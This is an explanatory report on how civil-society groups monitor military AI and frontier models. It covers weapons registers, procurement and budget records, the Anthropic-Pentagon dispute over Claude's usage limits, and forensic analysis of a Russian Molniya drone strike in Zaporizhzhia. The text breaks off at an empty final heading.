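# Independent civil society monitoring of military AI and frontier AI capabilities

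## Who monitors military AI and frontier models from outside

Independent monitors of military AI work outside armies and AI companies, collecting and publishing evidence about what AI systems can do and how armies use them. Campaign research teams keep lists of weapons, casualty recorders document deaths strike by strike, and model evaluators test the newest AI models. Rights organisations, research institutes and newsrooms add legal analysis, procurement research and testimony. Much of this work first focused on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN treaty. It now also covers targeting software and the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots.

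Evidence about military AI is hard to get, mostly because the AI is software. A drone that picks its own target can have the same airframe, engine and camera as one that a pilot steers remotely. Targeting software leaves even less physical evidence. On 28 February 2026 a missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Allam's *The US built a blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* reports that the open-source research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that Bellingcat and others identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk. Of the parties to that war, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks, so the fragments point to a US missile, but they don't show whether a program had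 proposed the school as a target. With AI models the obstacle is access, because the company that trains a model learns first what it can do and chooses who else may test it before release.

### The basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human input. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives the example of Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the source. Autonomous weapons don't have to use AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that some people class landmines as autonomous weapons.

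States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Most other states hold that selection already includes identification. The three states object that a definition without "identify" could cover guided missiles. Anyone who compiles a list of autonomous weapons therefore takes a side in this dispute. Some cases are also borderline, such as "last mile targeting", which *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats separately. Here, AI takes over the end of an attack for a weapon that has limited autonomy or has lost contact with its operator.

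A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or locates targets for people, who formally make the decision to attack. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer by the casualty recorder Airwars and the AI Now Institute, works through a fictional case. An army's software detects a phone near a disused community centre and matches it to a 30-year-old man. It uses his calls, social media and camera footage to rate his likely membership of the opposing army at seven out of ten, which is high enough to classify him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating. If the rating is wrong, it leads to harm when the analyst accepts it. An autonomous weapon can turn the same kind of error directly into an attack, which is the main difference in risk that Blanchard and Bruun draw between the two kinds of system.

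Human control means that a person has the knowledge, time and authority to judge and limit an attack. The analyst in the story has the authority to reject the score, but no time to read all the evidence and no way to check the machine translation of the man's messages. Something similar may have happened in Gaza. A +972 Magazine investigation cited by Human Rights Watch reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant.

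Whether that breaks the law depends partly on whose interpretation is used. Some states argue that the law of war requires "meaningful human control". A newer formula, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", won wide support in the CCW talks in 2025, but Bruun and colleagues report that states interpret it differently. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) see such control as an implicit requirement of existing law, while the United States sees it as useful guidance on how to comply. Evidence of a 20-second review could therefore show a violation under the interpretation Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC share, but only poor practice under the American one.

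The kill chain is the sequence of military steps from collecting data to striking a target and assessing the result. Airwars and AI Now split it into six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, identification, selection, strike, and post-strike assessment. Blanchard and Bruun condense published military doctrine into four phases and place autonomous weapons in only one, mission execution, whereas decision-support systems can work across several. In AI Now's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, describes algorithms chained together, each with its own flaws and each feeding the next, but an investigator at the bomb site sees only the end of that chain.

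A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as some models in Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A simple one gives a model a hundred programming tasks and counts how many it completes. Armies also use the word for part of the testing they do before fielding a system, and Human Rights Watch argues that adoption has moved faster than that testing. The two kinds of evaluation are distinct, so a model's good score in a laboratory does not establish that a targeting platform containing it is reliable.

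### Why weapons and frontier models are watched together

Ten years ago, a researcher could follow autonomous weapons without knowing much about commercial AI, but military systems now include general-purpose models. In February 2025, Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, described reports that Israel was using US-made models in war as the first confirmation of commercial AI models "directly being used in warfare" (AI Now Institute, *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war*, 2025). That same month, Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

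The clearest case so far is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 and uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite imagery. Google worked on it first but left after employee protests, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the imagery with other intelligence on one screen. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces reportedly used this system, with Claude integrated, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association.

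A company's usage policy can therefore become a military issue. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". People who test Claude and those who count deaths in Iran are now, to some extent, studying parts of the same system.

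Tests of frontier models are only partly useful for monitoring military AI, however. Maven's image recognition is a different technology from a language model, and a test of reasoning or coding does not measure how well the software spots vehicles in a desert, where its accuracy can fall below 30%, according to Airwars. A report that Claude was part of the platform also does not establish what Claude contributed to the choice of any particular target.

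### The kinds of monitor

Campaign research teams collect public statements and information about weapons. One such team is Automated Decision Research, which Stop Killer Robots created in 2021 and launched in 2022. It tracks which states support a treaty and follows existing or announced weapons with features relevant to the debate. Its paper *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes ten such weapons and distinguishes those that apply force based on sensor inputs from those for which an operator sets the exact place and moment of the attack. In 2025, Stop Killer Robots widened its mandate beyond autonomous weapons to include AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The campaign, which has 301 member organisations, spent only about 53,000 Swiss francs on research and monitoring between August and December 2025, excluding staff costs.

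Casualty recorders start from the people harmed. Airwars, a British organisation, documents reported civilian deaths incident by incident and grades its sources. Armies sometimes later accept its finding that civilians died. In August 2026, after Airwars had documented the US bombing of Yemen strike by strike, an official US review accepted that two attacks there had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). Such records can provide strong evidence of who died and who dropped the bomb, but they were not designed to show which software an army used.

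Rights organisations gather facts and assess them against the law. Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and assessed the risk each posed to civilians. Amnesty International has staff working on both arms control and technology. Privacy International investigates state surveillance and the companies that enable it, and takes cases to court. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* lists all three organisations on the campaign's steering committee, and Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021. When they and the campaign agree on a policy, their agreement should therefore be counted as one coalition's position rather than as several separate endorsements.

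Research institutes work mostly from documents and technical expertise. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) uses open sources to compare weapons, law and state positions. Palantir, OpenAI, the ICRC and governments also attended a SIPRI workshop on bias in military AI. AI Now contributes engineers who can explain how a targeting system fails. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, studies the business of military AI, including the Pentagon's cuts to weapons testing and civilian risk assessment.

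These groups do not all want the same thing. Human Rights Watch call for a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit that also works to reduce civilian deaths, thinks AI could help armies "improve their track record on civilian casualties", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

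Newsrooms get accounts from insiders, which other monitors usually cannot. The reporting on Lavender, for example, drew on accounts from Israeli intelligence officers. Reporters also publish jointly with other monitors, as The Independent and The Intercept have both done with Airwars.

Model evaluators are the newest kind of outside monitor. METR, an American nonprofit, gives AI models tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people take to do the same work. Epoch AI, a research institute, gathers data on test scores, computing power and data centres. Both can examine a model once the public can use it, but they need the company's permission to test it before release.

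### State institutes, contractors and inspectors

The UK AI Security Institute does work much like METR's but is part of the British government. It therefore has government money, as well as access to officials and secret material that a nonprofit would struggle to get, but ministers can change its task or close it.

The Pentagon's recent cuts show how quickly a government can cut back its own work on civilian harm. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the department had cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to a summary of that reporting in Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, and those who remain may not investigate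 the Minab strike. The cuts affect outside monitors too. When Airwars tried to send casualty records to the US Southern Command, the command replied that it had no infrastructure to deal with them.

A company or army that hires a contractor to test a system typically sets the questions and can keep the results private. An independent evaluator may rely on the same company for early access, which is a weakness, but it should be free to choose its own questions and publish what it finds.

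The Chemical Weapons Convention gives international inspectors a legal right to visit declared chemical plants. No treaty gives anyone a comparable right to examine an army's targeting software, so everyone described here relies on public information, leaks and what the owner agrees to show.

### Four steps from observation to delivery

All monitors have to observe something, attribute it, state a finding with the right degree of confidence, and deliver it to someone who can use it. One investigation by Airwars and The Independent shows all four steps.

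Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, died on the night of 2–3 February 2024, when a US strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. Airwars interviewed his brother and obtained the Pentagon's letter of condolence to the family.

Attributing al-Rawi's death meant establishing who killed him and whether AI had played a part. The US military had already accepted responsibility for one civilian death in that night's strikes. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, had said publicly in 2024 that Maven's algorithms helped identify the targets, of which there were more than 85. Asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The case for AI involvement therefore rests on Moore's statement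 about the whole night's strikes, with no record for this one. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the targeting technology, so such a record may never have reached the investigators.

Airwars worded the finding cautiously. It wrote that the investigation "appeared" to have identified the first civilian death that the US has accepted from an AI-assisted strike, and put a question mark in the headline. An entry on Minab in an incident database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, is less cautious. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", states flatly that Maven's recommendations contributed to a mistaken attack on the school (OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026)). The explanation below the summary refers to the use of AI in the wider campaign, a much easier claim to support.

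Airwars and The Independent published their findings on 10 March 2026, ten days into the war with Iran, when the role of AI in US strikes was already in the news. Other findings go directly to officials. Human Rights Watch wrote a briefing for a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat’s Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) shows weapons from a public register on its cover.

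Years can pass between one step and the next. In 2019, a US helicopter attack in the Syrian village of Barisha killed two farm workers and maimed a third, who told his story to the American broadcaster NPR that year. The public learned only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, that Maven's algorithms had detected the workers' vehicle after human observers missed it (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The US military rejected the survivor's claim and has not released the results of a second review.

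## Weapons registers, contracts and budgets

A weapons register is a public list of weapon systems that a monitor compiles from brochures, company videos, government announcements and contracts. Registers give diplomats named products to discuss when they might otherwise argue about hypothetical machines. The registers depend heavily on what manufacturers and armies choose to publish, so monitors also study tenders, contracts and budgets, which governments have to produce to spend money.

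### Who keeps registers, and what they include

Automated Decision Research, the research team of Stop Killer Robots, keeps a weapons monitor separate from its register of state positions. It opened the monitor in 2023 with 25 systems and planned to add more. The monitor is not limited to autonomous weapons, and a weapon can qualify while still in development. Stop Killer Robots wrote at the time that not all of the 25 were autonomous weapons in the sense of using sensors to detect targets and apply force to them directly, but that they pointed to trends.

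A second register, Autonomous Weapons Watch, supplied the pictures on the cover of the Future of Life Institute's guide for diplomats. The six systems shown are the Altius 600 and the UTAP-22 Mako from the United States, the Lanius and the Seagull from Israel, the Sharp Claw from China and the Arion-SMET from South Korea. They include aircraft, ground vehicles and a boat. All are uncrewed, but that does not establish how much each one does without an operator.

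An older dataset, in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), instead sorted systems by the functions they could perform autonomously. A boat that steers itself and a gun that aims itself then fall under different headings, even if both makers advertise "autonomy". A list of products is easier for a diplomat to use, but sorting by function makes the counts meaningful.

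A usable register entry should give the weapon's exact version, its maker and its status (announced, tested, sold or fielded). It should also list each function the weapon performs alone, with a source for each, and the date someone last checked the entry. The version and date matter more for software than they did for tanks, because an update can change what a weapon does without changing its name or appearance. A drone that needed an operator to pick its targets last year may no longer need one after an update. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) note in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that armies can acquire AI as part of a new platform, as an upgrade to an existing system or as software shared by several systems.

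### A loitering munition, worked through

The Altius 600 on the guide's cover is a small tube-launched drone made by Anduril, an American weapons company founded in 2017. Anduril also sells an armed version, the Altius 600M, which is a loitering munition like Israel's Harpy. The person compiling the register has to decide at the start whether the 600 and 600M are one system or two, because evidence about the unarmed drone may not apply to the armed one.

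Anduril's main selling point is Lattice, a software platform first used in its surveillance towers on the US border with Mexico. Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report, that Anduril's drones rely on Lattice to communicate with each other and their operators, identify and track targets for strikes, and maneuver defensively. Software that identifies and tracks targets does not necessarily select and attack them. It could mark every vehicle in view and leave a person to choose among them.

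Suppose the company then releases a video in which the drone circles, a box appears around a truck on the operator's screen, and the drone dives into the truck. The video would show that the drone can fly and hit a truck, and probably that software was tracking the truck, but not whether a person or the software chose it. An operator could have clicked on the truck before the box appeared, the software could have picked it out from several vehicles and asked for approval, or the software could have attacked without anyone's approval. The footage would look nearly the same in all three cases, particularly after editing.

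Toh and Ayoub list a $94 million US Navy contract from February 2025 for Anduril to produce loitering munitions and supporting hardware. Their entry does not name the model, so it shows that Anduril sells loitering munitions to the Navy but not that this one is among them.

Most of what diplomats care about remains unknown, including whether the drone can choose a target without approval, whether the Navy's version has that function, and whether the operator can call off the dive. Researchers who take apart a recovered drone may be able to answer some questions about its hardware. Until someone does so, the cautious coding for the entry is "reported to identify and track targets; selection without approval unconfirmed", with the video cited only for the first part.

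### How the definition changes the count

Part of the difficulty is the word "select", which the Pentagon also uses in its definition of an autonomous weapon. Heather Roff, who researches autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute that this definition is problematic "because we don't really know what 'select' means here", and asked whether it meant "detect". If it does, many more weapons count as autonomous, because many sensors detect things. She also pointed out that the line between an autonomous weapon and an automated one, which follows a fixed program, is often unclear.

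*Stop Saying “AI”*, by Nathan Wood and six co-authors, argues that debates about military AI go wrong because critics attack "AI" in general, when each objection applies only to some systems. For example, the risk that a tired analyst will approve whatever the software proposes applies to decision-support systems. It matters little for a drone that has lost contact with its operator, where the danger is that the drone hits the wrong target. The paper therefore separates software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, and both from weapons. It then divides weapons into those that use AI only for the last stretch of an attack, those that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and swarms.

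Campaigners who read the same brochures correctly can still report different numbers of autonomous weapons, because they define the term differently. In a hypothetical register of 25 armed drones, ten can fly a route by themselves but need a person to aim and fire. Nine can finish an attack on a target that a person has already picked, even if the radio link fails. Six can search an area and attack what they find. A campaigner who counts any autonomy would report 25 autonomous weapons, one who counts any autonomy during an attack would report 15, and one who counts only weapons that find their own targets would report six.

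The ten examples in the Stop Killer Robots paper *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* include the Kargu, a loitering munition, but also Agile Condor, a high-performance computer built into other equipment. Agile Condor belongs in a paper about where the technology is going, since it could let a drone process sensor data on board, but counting it as a weapon would be a mistake. Widening the definition of AI can also bring in things that don't belong. Wood and his co-authors warn that one popular textbook definition, "agents that do the right thing", arguably covers a toaster.

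They also accept that their approach is limited because it classifies systems and largely sets aside how armies use them. They think context usually matters more than the system itself in determining whether a use is permissible. A loitering munition that hunts radars over open sea raises different problems from the same weapon over a city. A register built on their categories would still need a separate record of where and how armies used each weapon. Brochures rarely contain this information.

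### Why brochures mislead in both directions

Brochures exaggerate because they exist to sell. Goussac and Boulanin list hype that hides what AI can really do among the problems armies face when buying it. Armies can at least demand a demonstration, but outsiders have less evidence to judge by. *Stop Saying “AI”* reports only that Palantir "claims" its MetaConstellation platform can automatically alert users when certain conditions occur, and notes that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny.

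Test results are the best check on the claims in brochures when a monitor can get them, and they can show poor performance. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2021 Air Force test in which a target recognition system correctly detected missile threats only 25% of the time, because the sensor footage came from a different angle than the training footage. They also cite Bloomberg's report that Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions, compared with 84% for soldiers. The Pentagon's main testing office publishes an unclassified annual report on its weapons tests, so the cuts to its staff and budget are likely to leave monitors with fewer results for checking brochures.

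The same brochures can also conceal autonomy, because armies classify some functions and makers may want to reassure buyers who worry about human control. A phrase such as "human in the loop" can describe a person who approves each target or one who only launches the drone. Brochures can also easily leave out backup modes. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon is investing heavily in drones that can keep striking targets after losing contact with their operators. A brochure could truthfully describe such a drone as operator-controlled, since an operator controls it whenever the link works. The autonomous mode would take over when an enemy jams the link, as happens routinely in a war like Ukraine's.

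A register should therefore record a feature missing from a brochure as "not stated" rather than "no". Monitors will undercount autonomous capabilities if they treat all unmentioned features as absent and overcount them if they accept every marketing claim, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Tenders, contracts and records requests

Buying a weapon produces more documents than advertising one. Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical purchase into six phases: assessing needs, writing technical requirements, finding suppliers and inviting bids, evaluating the bids and choosing one, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result. The middle phases produce most of the documents outsiders can read, especially tenders, which describe what an army wants before any company has promised to supply it. For software, however, the phases often overlap and repeat,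 so the documents may be out of date soon after filing.

A request for bids can reveal a lot about how a military plans to use AI. A Pentagon contest in January 2026, for example, offered $100 million for prototypes of software that directs swarms of drones on a commander's orders. Toh and Ayoub report that under one successful entry, led by the company Applied Intuition, an OpenAI model would turn voice commands into machine-readable instructions. That is an unusually specific account of what a frontier model would do near a weapon. Translating orders is a narrower role than choosing targets, but a mistranslated order could still send drones to the wrong place.

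The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries paid for Goussac and Boulanin's study, which drew on policy documents, public statements, academic research, a closed workshop and interviews with procurement officials and other experts. Even with that access, Goussac and Boulanin concluded that it "remains difficult to establish" how states apply their commitments to responsible military AI when they speed up its procurement. They recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test procedures. A monitor could then compare a weapon's published performance with the buyer's standard.

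For the Brennan Center report, Toh and Ayoub combined US procurement data with budget records and interviews. They found that the Pentagon paid Palantir $903 million and Anduril $912 million in fiscal year 2025, compared with $76 billion for Lockheed Martin, the largest defence contractor. From 2016 to 2025, Anduril's defence revenue grew by a median of 143% a year, the highest rate among the 100 largest contractors, and Palantir's by a median of 54%. These growth rates somewhat overstate both companies' success, because Anduril started from almost nothing and a list of the 100 largest contractors in 2025 leaves out start-ups that failed before then.

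The report's most useful feature is that it gives both a ceiling and an obligated amount for most contracts. The ceiling, which is the figure usually used in headlines, is the most the government may spend under a contract. The obligated amount is what it has legally committed so far.

| Contract (start date) | Obligated, $ million | Ceiling, $ million | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir, Army software agreement (July 2025) | 71 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
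| Anduril, augmented-reality headsets (April 2025) | 139 | 22,000 | 0.6% |
| Anduril, defences against small drones (March 2025) | 54.5 | 2,500 | 2% |
| Palantir, Maven Smart System (June 2024) | 293 | 1,275 | 23% |
| Anduril, loitering munitions (February 2025) | 94 | 94 | 100% |

The Palantir agreement is worth "up to $10 billion", but the Army had committed less than 1% of that by the time of the report. The same caution applies to the report's own estimate that AI-related programs for autonomous systems and intelligence could cost more than $75 billion, because its examples include the headset contract and the Palantir agreement at their full ceilings of $22 billion and $10 billion. The estimate also relies on the $25 billion that Congress appropriated for the Golden Dome missile shield, which will use AI, but much of that money will go to other things.

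Contract databases omit classified contracts and give few details about what a contract is for or whether the supplier delivered. When the government buys through a reseller, the entry may not name the company that developed the software. About half of the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of contract that it favours for prototypes, go to groups of companies, and the public record sometimes omits members of the group or how they split the money. The Army has merged 75 contracts with Palantir into one, which may save money but leaves outsiders with fewer entries to follow.

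Toh and Ayoub report that between 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon removed contracts for drone and satellite surveillance and for an intelligence-sharing system from public databases. Monitors who rely on such databases should therefore save a copy of each entry as soon as they find it.

Records requests can fill some of these gaps. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for documents, and citing a contract's identifying number makes the request more specific. Asking the Army for test reports under contract W519TC25D0039, its large agreement with Palantir, is more likely to work than asking for everything about AI. However, the act has broad exemptions for trade secrets and commercial information, and Toh and Ayoub write that these make it hard to learn even the basics of how a vendor's system reaches its recommendations. Vendors have also invoked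 confidentiality agreements to make police and intelligence agencies withhold information. Sometimes the agency may not have the document because the company kept the data. Leaked contracts have occasionally revealed what requests could not, as with Microsoft's services to the Israeli military.

### Tracing the $13.4 billion

In June 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal year 2026. This figure is not a measure of American spending on military AI or on autonomous weapons, although it is widely cited as one or the other. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) lists it among "innovation and modernization investments" as money for "autonomous and remotely operated systems across air, land, and above and below the sea". The total therefore includes machines with a person at the controls, such as remotely operated drones, which are not autonomous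 in the sense that matters for a treaty.

The breakdown comes from a press conference, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*. A reporter from DefenseScoop asked for the total request for artificial intelligence and how it compared with 2025. The official gave the $13.4 billion figure for autonomy but no total for AI. Of that amount, $9.4 billion (about 70%) was for "unmanned and remotely operated aerial vehicles", $1.7 billion for vessels on the water, $210 million for ground vehicles, and $1.2 billion (about 9%) for software and other technology that lets these systems work together.

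The official transcript gives "$7.34 million" for underwater systems, but Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* gives $734 million. The larger figure is probably right, because it brings the sum of the parts to about $13.24 billion, close enough to the $13.4 billion total for rounding to explain the difference. With $7.34 million, the parts come to only about $12.5 billion. Anyone who copied the transcript without adding up the parts would understate American spending on underwater drones by a factor of 100.

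The $13.4 billion is too broad a measure of spending on autonomous weapons, because some of it is for systems that have little to do with attacking. At the same briefing, a Navy official said that the Navy's $5.3 billion share included three MQ-25s, drones that refuel piloted jets in flight. These may well be highly autonomous, but they do not select targets. The figure is also too narrow a measure of spending on military AI. Toh and Ayoub warn that it leaves out items such as the cost of adding AI to other surveillance and weapon systems.

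The total is also hard to check line by line. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, described a search of the detailed budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated" that found the money spread over 348 budget lines. Keyword searches are quick and other researchers can repeat them, but they can return a program that mentions autonomy once and miss one that describes it in other words. A careful monitor would read a sample of the 348 lines to see how many mention autonomy only in passing.

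Comparing years is even harder. Officials told reporters that the 2026 budget was the first with a separate section for autonomy, but Toh and Ayoub list autonomy requests of $3.7 billion for 2020 and $1.7 billion for 2021, then no figures until the $13.4 billion for 2026. Their separate series for AI runs from $927 million in 2020 to $1.8 billion in 2025, with no total for 2026. A chart combining these numbers would mostly show changes in how the Pentagon categorizes its spending.

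Spending on drones has very likely risen fast, but the Pentagon's 2026 and 2027 budget requests do not show that spending on autonomy quadrupled, because they group programs differently. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted $53.6 billion in 2027 for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", four times the 2026 figure. The 2026 description did not mention contested logistics, which means supplying troops under attack. The 2027 request also put "collaborative combat aircraft", AI-enabled drones meant to fly alongside piloted jets, in a different $21 billion category with munitions and counter-drone technology. In 2026, counter-drone work had been a separate item of $3.1 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*.

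These figures are also only requests. The $961.6 billion defence request for 2026 depended on two bills, one of them a $113.3 billion package that Congress had not yet passed when officials presented the budget. To find out what the Pentagon spent on autonomy, a monitor has to compare the request with what Congress approved and then with the contracts.

### What the Anthropic dispute brought into the open

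Contract terms can show how a supplier thinks a military might use its product. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototype AI agents for "a variety of mission areas", which could cover anything from paperwork to targeting. It later certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for use on classified systems. For most of that time, the public knew little about which uses the companies had agreed to allow.

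The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over Claude changed that. US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, in which they captured President Nicolás Maduro. Toh and Ayoub trace the dispute to that report. Anthropic wanted to keep its two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

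Outsiders can infer from this exchange that Anthropic thought both uses were plausible enough to be worth a dispute with a major customer. The Pentagon's position makes the law the only limit, and states disagree about what the law requires of autonomous weapons. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it lets officials skip the senior review of a fully autonomous weapon in cases of "urgent military need". A model available for all lawful uses would therefore be available for some autonomous weapons, at least as the Pentagon reads the law.

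The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in charge of weapons. A government might reject a clause forbidding a particular use of a model because it wants to use the model that way, or because it objects to a supplier having any veto over military operations. The US government's public statements are consistent with either motive, and they don't describe what Claude did in Venezuela.

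Outsiders cannot see what soldiers asked Claude, what it answered or whether anyone acted on the answer, because that information is classified. Anthropic provides the military with access through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, so a search of contract databases for "Anthropic" could miss much of the military's use of Claude. The published terms also don't explain how a company would find out that someone had broken the two limits on a classified network.

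### From purchase to use

None of these methods shows that an army used a system. In 2018, for example, the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that combine augmented reality with AI. A monitor who looked only at the contract would have recorded one of the largest military AI projects in the world. But Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, according to Toh and Ayoub, and the Army eventually reassigned the work to Anduril.

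A system that appears in a budget may never be used. Congress may refuse the money, the army may spend less than the contract's ceiling, the product may not work, or soldiers may leave it in storage. A weapon may also be in service without a visible contract. The Pentagon's inventories of its AI projects are secret, and unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023.

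Spending records offer evidence of whether a military uses an AI system. Maven began as a pilot project and is now a "program of record", which means that it has its own long-term funding in the defence budget. The Pentagon plans to raise spending on the Maven Smart System to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. A military is unlikely to keep paying more each year for software it doesn't use, so a pattern like this makes use probable, but it doesn't show whether the software was used in a particular strike.

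Researchers need a different kind of source to confirm what is only probable. Toh and Ayoub write that the Army has relied on Maven to help choose potential targets, citing a military news story about a field artillery brigade that had adopted the software and a Georgetown University study of how the 18th Airborne Corps used it.

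## Examining the wreckage of weapons

A recovered weapon is better evidence of use than a contract, because somebody must have launched it. Investigators can learn from the wreckage which parts the weapon contained and sometimes who made them and when. If the memory survives the explosion, they may recover the software too. It is much harder to tell from the remains whether a person or a program selected the target.

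### The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at or near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The first reports, such as prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, gave two dead and nine injured. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

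In August, The New York Times published an investigation into the strike. Ukrainian officials, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told the newspaper that the drone's own software had picked its final target. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that Russia builds in large numbers and normally controls by radio. *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone…*, a summary by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, lists the observations behind the claim. The table shows what each observation supports and what else could explain it.

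| Observation | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator | Nobody steered the drone over an ordinary radio link | A fibre-optic cable, a built-in mobile-phone modem, or a route fixed before launch |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | None of them was sending video back to a pilot | Cables, fixed routes, or signals that the detectors missed |
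| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could process camera images on board | Navigation, or following an object that a person had picked |
| Unencrypted terrain images | The drone could find its way without satellite navigation | The same images would guide a drone to a fixed point |
| Code said to show categories of target | The software could recognise certain objects and attack them | Categories left over from general training, or a function that nobody had switched on |

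A live pilot is unlikely, and the missing antenna and the radio silence are stronger evidence of this together than separately. A drone without a visible antenna could still use the mobile network, but its modem would emit signals. A drone on a fibre-optic cable emits none, but it carries a spool, and the published accounts of the wreckage mention no spool. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who was then advising Ukraine's defence minister, said in July that Russia was still testing a fibre-optic Molniya.

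It is harder to rule out that the Molniya followed a fixed route. For decades, cruise missiles have found their way to a point chosen by a person by comparing camera images with stored pictures. The terrain images in the Molniya's computer could have been used in the same way.

The computer itself also reveals little about who selected the target. Even the ordinary Molniya drone uses machine vision at the end of an attack. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the operator first locks on to a target and the software then steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. The software follows a moving, high-contrast shape and does not distinguish a tank from a tractor. CSIS reports that all mass-produced Molniyas have this function, so investigators should expect to find some kind of image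 processor even in drones that depend on a person to pick the target.

Only the code bears directly on target selection. The investigators said that it showed which objects the drone's developers had trained it to recognise and attack, and The Insider reports that these included propane tanks. YOLOv5, a common free program for recognising objects, is usually downloaded already trained on 80 everyday categories, including people, cars and trucks. Finding "person" in a drone's code might therefore mean only that the developers had never deleted the standard list. Propane tanks are not on that list, so finding them in the code would suggest that someone had collected pictures of propane tanks and trained the software to recognise them.

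A list of the categories a program recognises doesn't show when the weapon will attack. An examiner would also want to find the instructions that the program follows after it recognises a tank, including what confidence level it requires, how it selects among several tanks, and whether it dives or continues along its route. The Ukrainian team may well have found those instructions, but the published accounts don't describe them.

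### Did the software select the people who died?

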